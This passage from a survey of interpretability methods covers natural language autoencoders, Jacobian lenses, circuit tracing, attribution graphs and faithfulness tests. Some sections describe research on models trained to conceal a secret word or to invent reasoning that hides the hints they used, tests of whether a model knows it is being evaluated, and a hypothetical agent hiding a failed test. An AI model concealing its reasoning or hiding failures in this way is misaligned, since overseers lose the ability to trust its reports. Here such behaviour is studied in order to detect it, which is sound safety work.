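Starting from plain copies of the model made training unstable, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking" at the end of each. They then trained both copies on these descriptions, which brought the score to 0.3–0.4. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation, the reconstructor tried to rebuild the activation from each description, and training made the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty kept the verbalizer's language close to its starting point. The final scores were 0.6–0.8.

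Two networks trained together could reach such scores by using a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The scores dropped only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and altering related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. In about half the attempts, the couplet ended with a mouse or a house instead.

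This could simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, but another experiment is harder to explain that way. The user asked Opus for an odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, and the resulting steering made odd answers much more common. The edit mentioned no number that the model could repeat. The behaviour itself, though, changed with small details of the prompt.

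Reinforcement learning improved the descriptions less than one might expect from the reconstruction scores. For Opus 4.6, a judge could answer 86% of simple questions about the text from the descriptions, up from 83% before reinforcement learning. NLAs also take a lot of compute, because each activation needs about 500 tokens of description. Anthropic uses them mainly to come up with hypotheses when auditing models, and then tests those hypotheses with other methods.

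### Calculating what a model is disposed to say

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no second model to write the description. Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in a result would change if each number in the input changed slightly. Here the input is the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t, and the result is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one, t′. The researchers average these tables over positions and 1,000 prompts:

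J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale it, and apply the model's final matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to produce now or later. The logit lens is the special case that leaves out J_ℓ, which amounts to assuming that all layers represent information in the same way. It works well in the last few layers but poorly in earlier ones.

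One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In the middle layers, the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer, and that the swap didn't work only because the "ant" direction already contained some "6".

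A word can also appear in the readout without mattering to the task. When Sonnet read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. Some computations use the information in the readout and others don't, so each use has to be tested with its own intervention.

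The original J-lens covers only concepts that are single tokens, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Part of that noise comes from the calculation, which works backwards through the layers. *R-lens* changes how errors build up along the way. On a prompt about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared in the new lens's readout at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. The new lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew on larger models. In nearly every model, removing its directions for the intermediate concept also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens's directions did, so the improvement was not limited to cleaner readouts.

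The averaging adds noise too. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) argues that only a small share of position pairs carry a strong signal, and proposes using only those. The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, follows a similar idea. It groups the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard bad clusters. It also includes the R-lens correction and filters out spurious tokens. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. This is the right thing to measure, rather than how clean the readout looks, because filtering out spurious tokens will make any readout look cleaner.

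Results on small models are less encouraging. In a replication attempt on GPT-2, *J-Lens* found that the plain logit lens ranked the right answer higher than the replicated lens did at all 11 layers tested. The replicated lens was calculated from only 30 text sequences at first, but increasing the number to 150 made almost no difference. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens finds something significant inside models, but warns against reading too much into explanations that people devise after seeing a readout.

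### When the description is invented

An oracle or NLA can produce a whole misleading story, not just misleading words as the J-lens can. Lek, Xia and colleagues (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026) had a language model split NLA descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text the studied model had read. For all four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. Yet a judge given only the descriptions could pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

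In one example, the text said that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the activation correctly focused on a person's real name, but gave the invented names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. An invented name of the right kind can help the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation, so training may reward it.

Evidence is mixed on whether training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude NLAs. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. This limited the growth in unsupported claims and kept much of the gain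 in useful information, but it doesn't directly reward truth either.

A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model. The first line of the couplet doesn't mention a rabbit, and an NLA is valuable because it can report plans that don't appear in the text. Checking against the text therefore measures the tool's reliability on claims that people can verify, but doesn't settle the most interesting ones.

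Those claims may also come from the describing model. A verbalizer is a capable language model, so when an activation suggests a chemistry exam, the verbalizer can add details that usually go with chemistry exams. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports cases in which the explanations drew on the verbalizer's own processing rather than the monitored model's. Lek and colleagues cite a study in which NLAs with different initial training reconstructed activations about equally well but gave explanations that differed in plausibility. When two such explanations disagree, we can't tell from the reconstruction scores which is right.

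An extra weakness of oracles is that the question suggests an answer. In oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, simple rewordings raised or lowered scores by about 10%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore asks whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment", then repeats the question with the options reversed.

Researchers have proposed several checks:

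- Look for repetition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often true than specific details, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true than isolated ones.
- Delete a claim and see whether reconstruction gets worse. True claims mattered more on average, but the results were too noisy to judge single claims.
- Keep the candidate descriptions fixed and swap in a different activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which extends lens readouts to longer phrases, uses this to test whether the ranking depends on the activation at all.
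- Use models with a known secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to 12 models trained to conceal a word, and the descriptions named it at 14–27% of positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered the word for most such models by describing how their activations differed from the original model's.
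- Change what the model ought to believe. Nobody can look up whether Claude thinks it is being tested, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. Mentions of testing in the descriptions fell or stayed level in every one.

The last check shows that the descriptions respond in the right direction, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model is 20% sure.

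### What a description has to predict

A description counts as understanding when someone can use it to predict something they didn't already know. For a single part, this means predicting when it is active on new kinds of text, including near misses and weak activations, and reporting both precision and recall. It also means predicting what effect suppressing or strengthening the part will have, and on which prompts it will have none. The second green latent passed this kind of test when researchers used its connections to find a question whose answer it did control, which they would not have found from the label "green" alone.

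Predictions made using a description of a whole activation should also be better than those made from the text alone. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests this by having a predictor say how a model's behaviour would change if its input were edited. The predictor can first use an oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) cites recent results from Karvonen and colleagues showing that activation-based tools added nothing on this task to what the model's written reasoning already revealed. The same paper found that reconstructing activations better did not necessarily mean reconstructing behaviour better.

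That result counts heavily against using these descriptions for everyday prediction. It applies less to models that conceal something or reason without writing it down, where the text is a poor guide and the secret-word tests found real information. In such a case, the description would pass if researchers used it to predict a specific change in behaviour that they had no reason to expect from the transcript, and the experiment then produced that change.

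## Tracing how the parts produce an answer

Once researchers know what individual parts of a network respond to, they still have to find out how those parts work together to produce an answer. They usually pick one narrow behaviour and follow the information from part to part. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set the example for this approach with its circuit for the "John and Mary" sentences in GPT-2 small.

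### The indirect object circuit

A typical prompt has Mary and John going to the store and ends with "John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 points on average. Three simple steps solve the task: find all the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

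For each sentence, the researchers made a partner from the same template with three unrelated names. Because no name repeats, the partner has no right answer. They then used path patching, a selective form of activation patching. Ordinary patching copies a head's output from the model's run on the partner sentence and lets it affect every later part of the model. Path patching sends the copied output only along chosen routes, such as from the head to the final scores without passing through other heads. This distinguishes heads that affect the output directly from those that affect it through other heads.

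The researchers worked backwards from the output. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the score gap. Three of them raised it, and these gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. To check that these three heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers. They then looked for the heads that control where the name movers attend, and for the heads whose output those heads use, and found 26 heads in seven classes overall.

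| Class of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | Uses that copy to produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | Carries the signal to the last token and turns the name movers away from "John" |
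| Name mover | Attends to the remaining name and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | Attends to the same name but lowers its score |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name when researchers have ablated the name movers |

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. The researchers inverted one at a time and found that the position matters more than the name.

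To the researchers' surprise, ablating all three name movers reduced the score gap by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. An ablation can therefore change the mechanism it is supposed to measure.

The circuit also led the researchers to predict that repeating both names would confuse the model, since it seemed to find the answer by detecting repetition. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" into the story, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a similar sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not in itself cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior the analysis had not covered.

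The circuit alone kept 87% of the score gap, though stricter tests showed that it was incomplete. It also omits MLPs that the model needs. The model still worked when the researchers ablated any single MLP after the first, but it failed when they ablated all the later ones together. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model, some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism.

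### Searching for circuits automatically

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide this kind of work into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts and a score to measure it. They decide which units to study, such as heads or neurons. Then they patch again and again to remove every connection the behaviour doesn't need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step. It goes from the output back to the input, replaces each connection's value with the one from the partner prompt, and removes the connection for good if

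D(full model, circuit without the connection) − D(full model, circuit with it) < τ.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. On these prompts, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

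However, the search tended to miss the negative name movers, because removing a part that works against the right answer doesn't hurt the score. The results also depended on the choice of score and partner prompts, and in one case on the order in which ACDC examined the connections.

ACDC has to run the model for every connection it tests, which soon becomes too expensive in large models. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

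estimated change in score = (z′ − z) · g.

Here z is the activation on the normal prompt, z′ is the activation on the partner prompt, and g is the rate at which the score changes with z. Computing this for all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small takes only two forward passes and one backward pass (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

The estimate fails when the score doesn't change at a steady rate. Suppose the score rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 2.5, then stays flat. The activation is 5 on the normal prompt and 0 on the partner, so patching lowers the score by 2.5. But the gradient at 5 is zero, so the estimate is (0 − 5) × 0 = 0, which wrongly implies that this part of the model doesn't matter.

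Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with integrated gradients. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients. If five blends give activations of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is −2, which is much closer to −2.5.

The difference was large on some of their six tasks. For subject-verb agreement, plain attribution patching failed to find a working circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections, partly because it underestimated the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP. Integrated gradients avoided this. On the "John and Mary" sentences, however, circuits found with either estimate levelled off at about 60% of the behaviour, while circuits found with real patching quickly passed 80%. *AtP* (2024) identifies two other reasons parts are missed. Gradients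 are a poor guide when attention is already near its maximum, and positive and negative effects can cancel out.

Recent measurements suggest the errors are often serious. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important parts, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One head in GPT-2's name circuit ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate, so a researcher who checked only the estimate's top 20 would have missed it.

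Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch. Zhang and Wang therefore add a term for how the gradient itself changes:

corrected estimate = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ = z′ − z and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The correction moved the misplaced head up to 12th. It can also overshoot if the patch is large. On the name task in Pythia-410M it raised the error from 22% to 47%, though applying it in five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%. On factual questions in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, even the five-step version reduced the error only from 53% to 49%. Estimates are a good way to draw up a long shortlist, but real patching still has to confirm it.

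ACDC leaves people to explain what the remaining parts do. AI agents could take over this job too, but a famous circuit is a bad test of whether they can, because an agent that appears to rediscover it may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe the indirect object circuit, including its main classes of heads, when simply asked.

### Attribution graphs

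An attention head or MLP does many unrelated jobs on different texts, so a circuit made of whole heads or MLPs is a coarse explanation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) builds circuits from latents instead. Its method extends *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) and produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one output token on one prompt.

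The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore

ŷ_ℓ = sum over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a_ℓ′,

where a_ℓ′ lists the strengths of the latents that read at layer ℓ′. Putting these predictions in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million latents, and the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts.

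That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers adjust the replacement model to each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at their values in the original run. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but this is no evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes would make up for anything the transcoder got wrong.

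Freezing makes the direct effects between latents linear. The influence of latent s on a later latent t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

the strength of s multiplied by the weight of the connection. All the influences on a latent add up to its input before the threshold. If a latent for "Austin" has an input of 8, for example, and 4 of that comes from latents for Texas, then Texas accounts for half.

Even a short prompt can have millions of these connections. The researchers remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then manually group latents with similar roles and test the resulting account by changing those groups in the original model.

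### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have identified Texas as the state and then retrieved its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In one, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. Latents for the word "capital" activated others that promote the names of capitals, and these and the Texas latents together promoted "Austin". The other route was a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

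The researchers then suppressed one group at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals made the model continue with something other than a capital.

In the best test, the researchers swapped one state for another. They took the California latents from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", activated them on the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the Texas latents. The model then answered "Sacramento". Suppression can change an answer by damaging the model, but damage is unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. Some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

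When the researchers intervene, they hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first latent in the model. Agreement was reasonable one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers.

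A graph can also show that a researcher's first guess was wrong. In about half of the poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude had planned a rhyme before writing the line. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only on reaching the end of the line. When Claude ended a couplet with "rabbit", they traced the word back through the graph to latents for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the preceding line break. Steering these latents changed the last word only when it was done at the line break.

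### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues give several reasons for these limits.

The graphs show what information moves between tokens but not why the model moved it. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it also followed "Aunt". Older studies of induction heads explained this step.

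Error nodes can hide the cause of a behaviour. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Claude refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious gap for safety, because a transcoder trained on ordinary text is most likely to fail on unusual inputs. The graphs also omit inactive latents, even when the answer depends on those latents having been suppressed.

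Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and it explains the answer to only one prompt. One test of whether the same latents recur across prompts used 12 prompts that Claude completes with "during". No latent was active on all 12, so the explanation for "during" may involve different latents from one prompt to the next.

Other groups have nevertheless taken up the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for models with public weights. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, described replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs.

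### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

A transcoder can predict every MLP output correctly and still compute it differently than the MLP does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small network with weights set by hand. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, and computes whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and the second combines the results.

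The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but its second-layer latents were never active. Its first-layer latents acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. A graph from this transcoder would therefore show a single step, even though the network computes the answer in two.

Training favours the shortcut because it penalises active latents. Once a latent is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty, which depends on the length of all its output directions concatenated into one vector. A single latent with four output directions of length 1 has a joint length of √4 = 2, while four latents with one such direction each have a total length of 4.

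The evidence from language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the influence on the top prediction came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, but single-layer transcoders spread it roughly evenly across layers. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar difference. Single-layer transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through successive layers, but the cross-layer version hid this.

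One reader of the work replied that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than true and false. The researchers answered that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different methods. The reader's test is more useful for predicting behaviour, but someone asking whether a model reasoned or remembered needs to know whether the explanation left out a step. The graphs seem to omit real steps more often than they add false ones. An intermediate step like Texas, confirmed by a swap, is therefore fairly safe to accept, but a graph without intermediate steps is weak evidence that the model took none.

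### Adding attention to the graph

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing explanation of attention. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from an earlier one, and the resulting score determines how much it attends to the earlier token. Researchers can split this score into contributions from pairs of latents, one from each position. The drawback is the number of latent pairs, which reaches 10,000 for every pair of tokens when each position has 100 active latents.

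In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic used this approach on 129 questions with two answer options each. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user first stated a harmful purpose. The model still seemed to represent which answer was right, because a "correct answer" latent was more active on the right answer than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. But the heads that normally retrieve the right answer no longer attended to it reliably.

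The cause was an interaction between a "refuse and redirect" latent on the query side and latents for harm on the key side, which together lowered the attention score. Suppressing the refusal latent alone restored accuracy to 93%. This is a good explanation of something the original graphs would have missed, but it has gaps. Suppressing the harm latent on the right answer didn't consistently restore accuracy, and error components interacted with the refusal latent in ways the researchers couldn't explain.

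### Long reasoning and agents

Each of these graphs explains one token, given the text before it. A model that reasons through a problem may write thousands of tokens, and each becomes part of the input for the next. On one acronym prompt, Anthropic's default pruning left 55 nodes in the graph. If every token of a 10,000-token answer had a graph that small, the graphs would contain 550,000 nodes in total, and a reader would still have to connect each graph to the next.

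Random sampling and text from outside the network also make answers hard to trace. Software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a single unlikely word can change the reasoning that follows. To explain the final answer, researchers also need to know what would have happened after a different word. An agent that uses tools receives outside text, such as a search result or an error message, and its later actions depend on that text. Over many turns, something the model wrote may cause an action an hour later.

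Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models do and what researchers can trace may widen as models grow. Attempts to automate reading graphs have so far covered only easier cases. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, for example, limits its claims to short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B and excludes long written reasoning.

Researchers who study longer behaviour have mostly used larger units of analysis or looked for warning signs. Google DeepMind used the decision to backtrack as the unit in its hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model. The hybrid recovered much of the reasoning model's performance, and the researchers didn't have to trace each token. Anthropic's search for worrying latents in transcripts can suggest what to investigate, but it doesn't show how those latents work together.

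Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, created a small test case for hidden influences on written reasoning. They trained Gemma 3 1B to use hints in multiple-choice prompts and invent plausible reasoning without mentioning the hints. The trained model scored 98% with hints and 38% without. They then used cross-layer transcoders trained on the original model to look for anomalies in the trained one. An anomaly could show that the model had changed, but not how a hint leads to an answer through several sentences of false reasoning.

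For a long run, the equivalent of the Texas swap would start from one decision, such as an agent's choice to hide a failed test. Researchers would predict which internal change should reverse that decision and what the agent would then do. Because the model samples tokens randomly, they would have to resume the run many times from that point, with and without the change, and compare how often the agent hid the failure.

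## Testing a proposed circuit by intervention

A circuit diagram is meant to show all the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. If it is right, researchers should be able to ablate everything outside the circuit and still get the behaviour. Wang and colleagues developed this idea into three tests for their "John and Mary" circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(X) is the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names when only the parts in X are left running.

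- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: F(C without K) is close to F(M without K) for every group K of parts in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there is some group K such that removing v makes a large difference once K is gone.

Completeness matters when a model has spare routes to an answer. Suppose it has two separate routes and either is enough. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly by the other route. Minimality involves a group K for the same reason. If the circuit contains both routes, removing a part of one makes no difference until the other is gone.

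The "John and Mary" circuit fell short of the model's gap of 3.56 by 0.46. Testing its completeness fully was impractical because its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random groups or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model stayed close. They then built groups one head at a time, choosing each head to increase the mismatch, and found groups for which the two differed by as much as 3.09. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, missed the model's gap by only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, it would have seemed the better explanation, even though random removals were enough to show that it was incomplete.

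### What an average can hide

Researchers often rescale faithfulness so that 0 means no better than ablating everything and 100% means the same score as the full model:

normalised faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated) / (full model − fully ablated).

Subtracting the ablated model's score matters if that model still does part of the task. With scores of 5 for the full model, 4 for the circuit and 3 for the ablated model, the circuit seems to recover 80% of the behaviour, but the normalised score is (4 − 3)/(5 − 3), or 50%.

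Even a perfect average can describe a circuit that is wrong on every prompt, as in this invented case:

| Prompt (invented numbers) | Full model | Fully ablated | Circuit | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 40% |
| Second | 4.5 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 160% |
| Average | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 100% |

On the first prompt, the circuit lacks something that supports the right answer. On the second, it lacks something that holds the answer back.

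Real circuits have this problem too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the "John and Mary" circuit on each prompt, using the simpler ratio of the circuit's gap to the model's. The scores varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores this extreme occur when the model's own gap is close to zero, and they make it important whether we average the gaps before dividing or average the percentages. Suppose the model's gaps on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5. Averaging the gaps first gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages (75% and 300%) gives 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first, which gave the lower figure for their circuit.

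### The ablation is part of the claim

Wang and colleagues got their 87% by replacing the output of whole heads with an average over other prompts. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. Scores fell when they used activations from a single other prompt (resampling) instead of an average, and rose substantially when they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads. The median score was well over 100% in the version closest to the original claim, which specifies both connections and token positions. They also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

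There is often no single correct choice of what to replace an activation with. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program. One of its attention heads uses a connection from the input only to learn each token's position. Resampling leaves this information intact, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection seems unnecessary. It seems essential when it is set to zero, because that destroys the information. Both results are right, and which one applies depends on whether knowing the position counts as part of the task. An earlier study had given three search algorithms lower scores because its reference circuit assumed zeros while the algorithms used resampling. When the reference circuit also assumed resampling, all three algorithms found it perfectly.

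In the "John and Mary" example, too, setting activations to zero tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model produce a name at all, whereas replacing them with their average over similar sentences tests only for the part that chooses between names. The wording of the prompts also matters. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which a search method found a markedly different circuit when prompts for the same behaviour were paraphrased.

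### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score is the better of two equal-sized circuits. They scored faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's on 100 prompts. They also ran a behavioural test on 100 different prompts. For most tasks, this test counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model. They called a pair misranked if the circuit that did better on the behavioural test had the lower faithfulness score.

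They first made candidate circuits by hand, replacing some parts of known circuits with the same number of other parts. Even without a search algorithm, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of candidate pairs on four language-model tasks under resampling. They then compared circuits that four search methods had found for the same tasks.

| Search method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros | Average behavioural loss, resampling |
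|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 points |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 points |
| Learned selection of connections | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 points |

The last column makes the resampling result less alarming. The researchers ran each test prompt three times with different replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point is three answers in 300. Many misranked pairs were therefore nearly tied. Replacing activations with zeros could lead to larger losses, averaging 11.75 points on the misranked choices for the method that learns which connections to keep.

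Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. A circuit's parts still receive signals from outside it, and an ablation replaces those signals. The replacements may disrupt one circuit less than another that reproduces the model's behaviour better. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs, each with a behavioural difference of at least half a point and ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts. They restored the original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and checked whether the better circuit now scored higher on faithfulness. They tried up to 50 combinations per pair and confirmed each success on the second set of prompts. This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

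This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to these errors, but 96% is not an estimate for misrankings in general, because the researchers picked persistent cases. The strength of this evidence also depends on how easily the same search would reverse correct rankings.

A deeper limitation is that the behavioural test also resamples everything outside the circuit. It therefore can't show how a circuit behaves in its normal surroundings, and a circuit could do well just because it still works with resampled signals. When both tests use resampling, they differ only in their prompts and in what they measure. A slight change in probabilities can alter the answer when two options are nearly tied, while a larger change may not when they are further apart. So the misranking rates show that faithfulness often disagrees with a reasonable measure of behaviour, but they don't show which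 circuit is closer to the model's mechanism. A published circuit isn't necessarily a reliable guide either. One for completing Python documentation matched the model's answer only 34% of the time in this test, and three of the four search methods did better on average.

### Self-repair

An ablation can also mislead because of self-repair. When researchers remove one part of a model, later parts may compensate for it, as the backup heads did for the name movers. Suppose a head normally adds 2.0 to the score gap, and later heads add an extra 1.6 when it is missing. Ablating the head then lowers the gap by only 0.4, which is how much the model depends on the head but less than the head contributes in a normal run. Researchers can measure the full contribution of 2.0 by holding the later heads at their normal values during the ablation.

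A complete explanation needs both numbers, because someone who wants to disable a behaviour has to know about the backup heads, even if they do little in a normal run. Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight backup heads already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while others divided their attention differently. They suspect, but did not test, that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would favour models with spare components.

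### Testing what the parts carry

A proposed circuit can include the right heads but misdescribe what they do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the description by making every swap that should be harmless if the description is correct. Suppose the claim is that a head passes on only the position of the repeated name. Replacing the head's output with its output from any other prompt that has the repeated name in the same position should then leave performance unchanged. If performance falls, the head also carries something else that matters. This claim would probably fail for the S-inhibition heads, since they also pass on the name itself.

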